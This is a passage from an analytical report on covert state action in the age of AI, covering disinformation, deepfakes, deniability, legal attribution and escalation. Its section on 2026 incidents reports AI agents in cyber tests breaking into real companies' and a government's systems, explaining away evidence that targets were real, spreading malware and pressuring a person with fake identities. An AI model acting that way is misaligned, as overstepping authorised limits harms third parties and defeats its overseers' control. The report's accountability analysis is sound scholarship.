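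Office paperwork also exposed a Chinese operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. If the user had also written the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

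| Front | Probable sponsor | Pose | What exposed it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, 2021–2023 | Russia | American news site | Journalists and academics | Tens of thousands shared one false story |
| Iranian network, 2025 | Israel, most likely | Ordinary Iranians | Shared habits, timing of posts | Usually small; some posts had 20,000–60,000 views |
| Campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | Chinese law enforcement | Ordinary internet users | Status reports edited with ChatGPT | Almost none |
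| International Burke Institute, 2025–2026 | Unknown; operators in Russia | Think tank in Israel | ChatGPT accounts, copied articles | Few views; related Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| Social Research Center, 2026 | Unknown; operators in Russia | Research centre in Latin America | Internal reports written with ChatGPT | Some news coverage, according to the operators |

The United States has also run networks of fake accounts. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East for years, some with AI-generated faces. Meta later linked the accounts on its own platforms to people associated with the American military. Most posts got no more than a handful of likes. In 2024 The Intercept published a procurement document in which American special forces asked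 for technology to create convincing online personas. One of the first operations OpenAI exposed was Israeli, according to Michigan Public (2024). OpenAI attributes few operations to Western governments, but this is weak evidence that those governments run few.

AI propaganda is not always a disguise. A 2025 study also called *Generative Propaganda* interviewed political consultants and influencers in India, who often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. They wanted to persuade people, and did not need to deceive them about where the material came from.

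### Whether hidden influence works

A sponsor that can produce content easily still needs people to see it. One batch of posts from Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, is a clear example. A user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular post had over 150,000 views, and its account had more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, and its account had 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts, so the difference must have come mostly from the accounts. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI did not solve the problem of distribution.

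OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. It runs from one, for posts that stay in a single community on one platform, to six, for operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of category three and the Social Research Center in category five, which no operation it had previously disrupted had reached. An Iranian network exposed at the same time had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Some of the evidence comes from operators' reports to their superiors, and the operators presumably had reason to exaggerate their success.

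An influence campaign can reach many people and have little effect. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied its activity on Twitter by matching about 1,500 American users' survey answers with the posts in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of those who saw many such posts were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes, though they could not rule out small effects, or effects through the news coverage that the operation attracted.

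Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test of covert persuasion by AI in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

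On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index based on three questions, the covert argument did have a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom delivered the covert message. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, chose a topic with many natural openings, and after five weeks added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. The chatbot still brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the message. Those who did encounter it changed their views much less than people in the open conversation.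 The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on the topic compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants with more openings for the message had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views did not change any more.

Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would probably persuade more people, but more users would realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

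The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to raise the topic within a day of that survey, the covert effect was about three times as large, though still under a third of the open one. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as causal, since those people may have differed from the rest. The experiment also covered only one issue, which few Americans feel strongly about, and participants knew they were in a study. The effect would probably be smaller on a more divisive issue, but it might be larger with a model trained specifically to persuade.

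States may still gain something by hiding their involvement. Velez and colleagues tested a familiar assistant that hid its intention to persuade, whereas a fake Iranian dissident or American newspaper usually argues openly and hides only whom it is arguing for. If such a front could keep people in a long conversation, the 21-point result might be the better guide to what it could achieve, but it would have difficulty getting people to talk to it at all.

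A foreign state could try to spread its claims through other people's chatbots by filling the internet with material for them to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a large network of pro-Russian websites, about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found such disinformation in only 5 per cent of the answers they tested, mostly on subjects few better sources had covered. NewsGuard had asked specifically about the network's false claims, so its figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

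### Forging a reason to act

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), by Daniel Byman, Chongyang Gao and colleagues, is an early account of what realistic AI forgeries, or deepfakes, might do in a war. Someone could use them to justify a war or an uprising, issue false orders, confuse an enemy, or turn allies against each other. Byman and colleagues recognized that democracies might be tempted to use deepfakes too, and proposed that the United States and its allies set up a formal process for deciding when to do so.

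A forgery can lead to conflict by deceiving a government into acting, as a successful false flag does. It can also give a government that has already decided to act a pretext to show its public and other states. On 31 August 1939, for instance, SS men faked a Polish attack on the German radio station at Gleiwitz, hours before an invasion that Germany had been preparing for months. The forgers of a pretext don't need to fool their own leaders, and may not need to fool many other people. Deceiving a government is much harder, because the fake has to reach officials who are still undecided and convince them before they have time to check it.

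Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came with several pretexts of this kind. On 3 February American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. They published no proof, and the film never appeared, so it is impossible to tell whether the announcement prevented it. Other staged evidence did appear. On 18 February the leader of the Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk released a video announcing an evacuation, but the file's metadata showed that he had recorded it two days earlier. Bellingcat examined images of a supposed roadside bombing and found that a victim's skull had been cut open as in an autopsy. Russia invaded on 24 February anyway. None of this needed AI, and better forgeries would have made little difference, because Russia's decision to invade did not depend on anyone believing them.

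Fakes meant to deceive the other side have done poorly. On 16 March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned of such a fake two weeks before, and Zelensky quickly answered with a genuine video. In June 2023 hackers used television and radio stations in Russian border regions to broadcast a fake speech in which Putin declared martial law. The Kremlin disowned it the same day. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. In each case the government concerned already knew what its leaders had said or what it had lost.

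The Evin Prison video fooled more journalists than most of these. About half an hour after it appeared, the network began telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. One post had 46,000 views, but the others had very few, and the attempt failed. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon, as they surely would have after the bombing even without the video. The video may have influenced how people abroad saw the attack, but there is no sign that it changed what any government did.

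None of these wartime fakes is known to have changed a government's decision, though older and simpler forgeries came closer. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which an Israeli minister threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and he publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had them too. A much graver step followed the false remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler in 2017, when four Arab states cut ties with Qatar within two weeks. But media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the remarks after Qatar had disowned them, which suggests that the governments wanted a pretext more than they believed the story. A few lines of text were enough in both cases, so a lack of realism had evidently not been holding forgers back.

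This record could be misleading, because a fully successful forgery would still be taken as real. Public fakes are also the easiest to expose, since the supposed speaker can see them and reply. He gets no such warning when a forged recording or call goes privately to one official. In the summer of 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. American officials noticed, and no harm is known to have followed. A similar message during a crisis, when a minister had minutes to decide and could not reach the real Rubio, seems more dangerous than any fake video posted on X.

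### Calling true evidence fake

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can also more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, first published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally round. Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, among opponents as well as supporters, when participants had read about the scandal, but made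 little difference when they had seen it on video. The claims also worked better than an apology or silence.

The difference between text and video matters for covert action because a photograph or film often makes the strongest public case against a state. The difference may not last. The experiments took place before anyone with a phone could make a realistic AI video, and participants may have trusted video more than they would now. A 2022 study by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow gave an early hint of this, finding that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine political videos without making them any better at spotting false ones. Repeating the video experiments with people who see AI videos every day would be the most useful test of whether the liar's dividend has grown.

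The experiments also concern American politicians and their voters. When a foreign ministry denies a massacre, its audience abroad includes people who may feel no loyalty to it and governments that have their own evidence. At home, though, the ministry may benefit from the same rallying effect, particularly during a war.

Some doubt about recordings is reasonable even if the accused state denies nothing. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a state's soldiers did or did not commit a massacre. If they did, there is a 60 per cent chance that a video of it appears. If they did not, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone forges one. Seeing such a video should make the observer about 97 per cent sure that the soldiers are guilty. If cheap tools raise the chance of a forgery to 20 per cent, the same video should make the observer only 75 per cent sure. The government in the earlier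 example on deterrence needed to be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliated, so it would do nothing, and the guilty state would escape retaliation without having to deny the massacre.

Other evidence can remove such doubts. When Russian troops left the Ukrainian town of Bucha at the end of March 2022, journalists filmed bodies in the streets, and Russia's defence ministry called the footage staged. The New York Times compared it with satellite images from mid-March, when Russian troops still held the town, and found dark shapes that matched the bodies in size and position. The denial persuaded few Western governments but, like the one over Crimea, it gave reluctant states an excuse not to take sides. AI makes this kind of claim more respectable, but the people who want to hear it already have a reason not to believe the evidence.

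After BBC Persian exposed the Evin video as a fabrication, someone who wished to deny the attack could have used the fake to cast doubt on the other evidence, a liar's dividend in reverse. But Israel had admitted the strike, and Human Rights Watch confirmed it with satellite images and witnesses. A fake picture of a real atrocity would do more harm if the state responsible admitted nothing, because exposing the fake would discredit the victims as well as the forger.

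### What records and detectors can prove

Detection software looks for traces that AI models leave in an image or recording. It can be useful, but it does much worse on real cases than in laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, and they scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard performance measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human specialists. Both detectors and forgeries have improved since then, and a detector trained on last year's models can miss fakes made with newer ones.

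Even a good detector makes mistakes that a guilty state can exploit. If 100 of 1,000 clips from a war are fake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips will flag 90 fakes and 45 genuine clips. A third of the flagged clips are real, and a government incriminated by one of them can cite an apparently neutral test in its defence.

People can still spot some fakes by eye, though visible errors are becoming rarer. In a music video that the Iranian network shared, one man walked backwards and a singer's neck tattoo appeared twice. Fittarelli and colleagues also used ordinary checks, which do not depend on how good the forger's model is. They confirmed with the BBC that it had not published an article carrying its name, and they found that several videos of supposedly new protests were older clips, cropped and reposted.

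Provenance records help honest people prove where their material came from. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that uses it attaches a record of how the file was made and edited, and signs this record with a secret cryptographic key. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. AI companies can also use the standard to label what their models produce, and some add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, that is meant to survive cropping and compression.

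A valid signature proves that whoever held a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the scene was genuine, since a camera that signs its files will also record actors and borrowed corpses. Signing can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture that it had not taken. A watermark is good evidence that a certain company's model made an image, but its absence proves very little, because a state can use an open-weight model that adds none. A missing C2PA record proves even less, because most cameras still don't create one and many social media sites remove it on upload.

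A news agency or an army that wants others to believe its footage can digitally sign it, and over time people may come to distrust unsigned footage from such organisations. Signing is less useful for exposing covert action, because the people most likely to film soldiers without insignia are frightened residents, who may not want to leave a record that those soldiers could trace to their phones.

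## Denial by blaming the machine

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials at first blamed a technical fault. Three days later, as evidence of a missile mounted, they admitted that the Revolutionary Guards had fired on the aircraft and blamed human error. The shooting was not a covert action, but a state accused of one can also switch to saying that the act was unintended when it can no longer credibly deny it.

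| Denial | What the state concedes | How it works with a proxy | How it works with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was not us" | Nothing | The state disowns any tie to the group | The state says that somebody else ran the agent |
| "We did not order it" | A link to whoever acted | The state says that the group disobeyed | The state says that a contractor or a junior unit launched the agent without approval |
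| "We did not intend it" | Its own part in the act | The state says that it backed the operation but not the result | The state says that its agent went beyond its task |

Good technical attribution can refute a state's claim that it did not carry out an operation, but it is much less useful when the state says it did not intend the operation, because intent depends on what officials wanted.

### Proxies and blame

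*Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (Williamson, 2024) reports experiments in three surveys that asked Americans to respond to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. The use of a proxy modestly reduced how much respondents blamed the foreign government, and also reduced their demands for sanctions on its senior leaders, but it did not change their support for more forceful American responses. A proxy therefore seems to protect a sponsor's leaders from personal penalties better than it protects their country from attack. Responses to hypothetical attacks are a limited guide to a real crisis, though, and governments may judge a proxy differently from the public.

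A leader may also hope to avoid blame at home by delegating the work. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* (Johnson 2019) examines this with private military contractors and concludes that the public regards them as inferior providers and still holds politicians accountable, directly or indirectly. Blaming a contractor is therefore a weak defence, and blaming the contractor's software may not be much better.

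*At arm's distance*, a Stanford dissertation, treats proxies and verbal denials as separate tools that states usually combine, because each makes the other more plausible. But a sponsor that wants to disclaim a proxy's acts has to give up some control over it. The National Interest's *Why States are Turning to Proxy War* points out that watching a proxy closely and demanding reports is often expensive, usually depends on information from the proxy, and makes the state's role harder to deny. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl distinguish sponsors with "hands-on" control over a rebel group from those that can only steer it with inducements. Sponsors limited to inducements can more honestly say they did not order an act, but they are less likely to get what they want.

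This trade-off is different for AI agents, because an operator can easily record every instruction and every step. A government that claims it didn't know what its agent was doing has to explain why it kept no records or did not read them. A government that wants to preserve this excuse has a reason to record little and give vague instructions, such as telling an agent to find out what a foreign ministry is planning without saying what it must not touch.

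### The accidents of 2026

A state's claim that its AI attacked a target by accident can be true. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three such cases, which the company found by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. The models were told to break into fictional targets and retrieve a piece of hidden information. They were also told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model reached a company's database. Another released malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

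Meta disclosed a similar intrusion on 6 August. It blamed a misconfiguration and said it was still investigating, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional target in Google's test had the same name as a real company. One contractor, Irregular, built the environments for the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. It said the same problems caused Google's incident and those at other companies.

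Google and Anthropic judged their models differently. In Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its model had caused no damage and had stopped once it determined that the systems were real. Google said this was not misalignment, which means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers want. Anthropic initially said something similar, calling its cases closer to an operational failure. Six weeks later it concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

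As far as anyone knows, nobody intended any of these incidents, but "we did not order it" would have been only half true, because the testers had ordered the models to break into something. Anthropic had also run its models without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. A state's cyber unit would presumably give similar orders and run its models without those safeguards too. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack, so accidents of this kind should be more common in intelligence and military work than elsewhere.

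The victims also could not easily have known that these were accidents. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, did notice when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* says that the company could tell an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, and called in law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later. If it had kept quiet, investigators might well have suspected a state.

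### Telling an accident from an order

The most useful evidence would be the agent's log, which contains its instructions and everything it did afterwards. A log can show fairly clearly whether somebody told the agent to attack a particular target, but it is much weaker evidence of why an agent misbehaved. Anthropic had complete logs and still changed its mind about the cause. Its first account relied on the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

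Anthropic restarted the models partway through their runs and changed the evidence available to them. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model that had released the malicious software mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had broken off its attack during the original incident but continued in most of the repeated runs. Investigators can't replay a militia commander's decision, but with an agent's log and the model itself, they could estimate how likely the same instructions were to produce the same attack.

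A government accused of sabotage would be unlikely to hand over the AI system's log, because it would show the government's methods and other targets. A rival would also suspect that the government had edited it. A record held by the model's provider would be harder to forge, but a state that runs an open-weight model leaves no such record. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its transcripts and talk to its staff, but an intelligence agency seems very unlikely to make the same offer.

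An outsider without logs has to judge whether an intrusion was ordered by looking at the target and at whether similar intrusions recur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that an intrusion was ordered. Suppose also that 90 per cent of ordered intrusions hit a target useful to the sponsor, compared with 5 per cent of intrusions by stray agents. If the target was useful, the chance that the intrusion was ordered rises to about 67 per cent. A second intrusion of the same kind, if independent of the first, raises it to about 97 per cent.

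The 2026 incidents show the risk of inferring intent from repeated attacks. In four separate test runs, an Anthropic model attacked the same company because the company shared a name with the fictional target. To the company, this would have looked like a determined campaign, but one fault caused all four attacks, so the later ones were not evidence of intent.

Asking who benefited has a similar weakness. An agent on a spying mission is already inside a network that its sponsor cares about, so if it breaks something by accident, the damage will fall on a useful target anyway. An observer can therefore learn little from the target about whether the damage was deliberate. Damage at a convenient time, such as the night before an invasion, would be more informative.

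Without logs, the best evidence of intent may be what the sponsor does afterwards. A spy has nothing to gain from telling a victim about an intrusion the victim has not noticed, so Anthropic's warnings to organisations that had noticed nothing are good evidence that it had not wanted the access. But slow disclosure does not prove guilt, because embarrassment and legal caution can delay an honest admission too. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) says that Google disclosed its incident only after The Wall Street Journal approached it, although Irregular says it had notified the relevant companies in late July.

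### The law of state responsibility

Under international law, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. Lawyers use "attribution" to mean treating conduct as the state's own, whereas technical attribution means identifying who carried it out. Investigators may know exactly who carried out an act while lawyers still disagree about whether it counts as an act of the state. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

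Whatever a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. An organ can be a ministry or a single soldier. In 1914, Mexican officers shot a French resident, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after failing to get money out of him. Nobody had ordered the killing, but an international commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had used their position as officers to carry it out.

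The conduct of private people usually does not count as an act of the state unless they were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contras. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras and helped choose their targets. To make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, however, Nicaragua also had to prove that it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. In 1999 a UN tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the court rejected that test for state responsibility.

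The United States still lost much of the case. The court held it responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the Contras, and for the mining of Nicaraguan harbours by people American agencies had paid and instructed. A state can therefore be responsible for helping a proxy even when it is not responsible for what the proxy does.

Pleading an accident may not clear a government of responsibility. Some rules require a particular purpose, but a state can break many others by mistake. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that lawyers increasingly rely on effects, causation and foreseeability instead of intention. They ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible.

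A state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to meet its obligation, but not if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. Since the summer of 2026, a government could hardly claim that it had no way to foresee that an AI agent told to attack one system might attack another. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a test, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

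An honest and reasonable mistake may excuse a state that wrongly thought it was under attack. The United States took roughly this position after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree. The excuse is of little use to the sponsor of a covert operation unrelated to self-defence.

Legal scholars disagree less about autonomous systems than the public debate might suggest. Pacholska argues that military AI can make it harder to hold individuals responsible, but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that the subject has received little attention. No international court seems to have decided a case about an AI agent.

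### Three invented cases

Suppose a military unit sends an AI agent into a foreign port authority's network to read its emails, and the agent shuts down the cranes. The unit is a state organ and the agent is its tool, so the shutdown counts as the state's act, much as it would if a missile had missed its target. Government orders not to touch the cranes would not change this, though they could affect which rule the state had broken. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercive acts, and it would be hard to call an accidental shutdown coercive. But the state would still be responsible for the damage under any rule that doesn't depend on its purpose.

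A government might instead argue that it had no effective control over what the agent did to the cranes, as if the agent were a disobedient proxy. This argument should fail. The control test exists because proxies are people with a separate legal existence who can make their own decisions and answer for them. An agent has no such standing, so lawyers should apply the test to the people who run it. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by supervising its weapons badly.

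In a second case, an intelligence service pays a company to copy a foreign ministry's files, and the company's AI agent also deletes them. The copying counts as the state's act because it follows the state's instructions. The deletion probably counts too if it was incidental to the job. If it clearly went beyond the job, the accuser would have to show that the state controlled that part of the operation. Officials who approved the agent's steps as it worked would be in a much worse position than officials who paid for the files and asked no questions. The defence "We did not order it" is most likely to succeed in law in a case like this, which unfortunately rewards a state for knowing little about its contractors.

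Finally, suppose a criminal gang's AI agent disables hospitals abroad while the police in the gang's own country know about it and do nothing. Because the state tolerated the attack but did not control it, the attack does not count as the state's act unless its government later adopts it as its own. But the state may have broken a duty of its own. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to harm other states' rights. That case concerned mines off the Albanian coast that had damaged British warships, and governments disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks. Where it does apply, the state has to explain why it did not stop the gang, even if it truthfully says that it did not order the attack.

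By contrast, Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some experts think prosecutors would struggle to bring domestic criminal charges over the company incidents, because nothing suggests that anyone designed the models to hack outside networks. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) also finds it unclear how computer misuse offences apply and who is responsible for an agent's acts. A lack of intent may therefore protect a company from prosecution but still leave a state responsible under international law for the same behaviour.

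That responsibility may have few consequences. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the main judgment, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid the compensation it owed. The accuser must also prove its case, and the accused government holds most of the evidence about orders and control. A claim of accident that would fail in court can still persuade an ally not to impose sanctions.

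### Whether autonomy adds a new denial

Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars already worry about states using military AI to shift blame for aggression. The best argument that this would be new is that the excuse works even after the state has been identified. Older denials mostly depend on some distance between the sponsor and the act. A government that blames its own AI agent can admit that investigators have the right country, the right unit and even the right computer, and dispute only its intent. If AI also helps investigators, as it does in some ways, this excuse becomes more useful as the older ones become less so.

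The excuse is also hard to contradict. An AI agent can't tell a journalist that it had orders, as a militia commander can, or confess, as a captured soldier can, and its sponsor may hold the only log of what it did. Before 2026, blaming a runaway program might have sounded absurd, but a government can now point to four leading AI companies that have admitted such accidents.

A claim that an attack was an accident can also suit the victim. A government that does not want a conflict can accept an apology for a malfunction more easily than it can ignore a deliberate attack, even if neither side believes the story. Syria could similarly treat Israel's unacknowledged strike in 2007 as a minor incident. Giving the victim a way to avoid conflict is perhaps the most plausible use of the excuse, and it would work best between states that already have a reason to let the matter drop.

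The main weakness of blaming the machine is that it admits sponsorship. A government that denies involvement can keep doing so for years, as Iran does about its cyber units. One that blames its own agent admits that it ran the operation and was inside someone else's network, which also supplies the hardest part of a legal case against it. The excuse also loses credibility quickly. After a second or third accident, other governments will conclude that the state is either lying or too careless to have such agents, and the difference may not matter much to them.

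The confession also invites demands for restraint. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public as well as public files. Nobody accused OpenAI of spying for the United States. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to the company's chief executive about its slow disclosure. He also ordered a forensic investigation, according to *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026). A rival's intelligence service could expect a harsher response than this company from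 a friendly country received, and would probably be believed less.

Higgins (2026) rejects this excuse even for companies. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, he objects that the word "rogue" excuses companies from responsibility, because OpenAI's agents do not appear to have had any restriction that would have stopped them from entering outside systems. He goes too far in denying that AI can act independently at all, since these agents took many steps that nobody had chosen for them. But he is right that whoever launches an agent without limits is responsible for the lack of limits, and this applies at least as well to governments.

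As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have excused a hostile operation by blaming an AI system. The nearest case came on 4 August, when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that agents in its own cyber tests had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". One agent had created false identities to press a person into approving malicious code. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. It said it had contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute disclosed this voluntarily, not in response to an accusation.

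A victim can test a sponsor's claim that its AI agent attacked by accident. It can accept the explanation and then ask the sponsor to withdraw its other agents, pay for the damage and let a trusted third party see the log. A state that had really lost control of its agent would have less to lose by agreeing than one that had ordered the attack. Refusal would make the excuse harder to use again, but it would not prove guilt, because even an innocent intelligence service has secrets to protect.

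## Whether deniable attacks lead to escalation

A government that has suffered a deniable attack can hit back hard to discourage the next one, or it can treat the doubt about who was responsible as a reason to hold back. Scholars disagree about which is more likely, partly because they use "escalation" to mean either how often a response goes further than the attack or how violent that response is.

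### Two expectations

One view is that deniability makes escalation more likely. Sukin and Hedgecock give the example of a state that attacks through a proxy. The state can carry on if the victim does nothing, and it loses little if the victim retaliates only against the proxy. The victim may therefore decide that only a harsher attack on the state itself will deter it.

The opposing view is that deniability makes escalation less likely. A government that retaliates may hit the wrong party, or appear to have done so if the accused state denies everything. It may also have to reveal how it detected the attack. Carson argues that a government may prefer to keep quiet about an attack so that hawks at home stay calm. Both camps point to how unfamiliar cyber operations are. Some scholars think people fear what they don't understand and lash out, while others think they become cautious.

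Sukin and Hedgecock try to reconcile the two views with the old image of conflict as a ladder. The likelihood of escalation is the chance that a response sits on a higher rung than the attack it answers, and the intensity of a response is how high its rung is. On a ten-rung ladder, a government escalates if it answers a first-rung attack with a second-rung response, but not if it answers a ninth-rung attack with an eighth-rung response, even though the eighth-rung response is far more violent. Sukin and Hedgecock expect deniable attacks to lead to escalation more often but at a lower intensity, because a state can bear the consequences of going up a step near the bottom of the ladder but not near the top.

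### The cadet experiment

Sukin and Hedgecock tested this on 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about a small American force training Somali troops. In the scenario, an attacker crosses the Somali border and kills or injures four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether this was an armed attack or a cyberattack. They also varied the attacker, which was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. An armed attack by Iran's army is the hardest of these combinations to deny, and a cyberattack by the group with no stated sponsor is the easiest.

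Cadets who read about the group with no stated sponsor first guessed whether a state was behind it, and 58 per cent thought so. All the cadets then chose one response. They could recommend armed force, a cyber operation or sanctions, against either a state or the insurgents. They could also recommend denouncing the attack or doing nothing.

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force or targeted the sponsor of a proxy attack. By that measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. After an attack by insurgents, 27.5 per cent escalated, compared with 13.5 per cent after an attack by Iran's army.

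Responses to deniable attacks were also milder. When Iran's army was the attacker, 27 per cent of cadets wanted to strike Iran with armed force, compared with only 7 per cent when the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored. Yet 71 per cent of the cadets who read about the sponsored group thought its ties to Iran were strong. Among those who read about a group with no stated sponsor, 72 per cent wanted to retaliate against the group and 8 per cent against the state they suspected.

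The cadets' written explanations suggest that they worried more about a wider war than about proof. Words beginning with "proport", such as "proportional", were among the most common. One cadet favoured hitting the Iranian-backed group, calling it "getting the point across in the safest manner". Only a few thought the United States would look bad if it struck Iran without being able to prove the connection.

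### How far the result depends on the scoring

The scoring is biased towards finding that deniable attacks lead to more escalation. An armed attack by Iran's army is already at the top of the escalation ladder, so no response to it can count as escalation, while a cyberattack by a proxy is near the bottom, so many responses can. Even cadets who picked their answers at random would therefore seem to escalate more often after deniable attacks.

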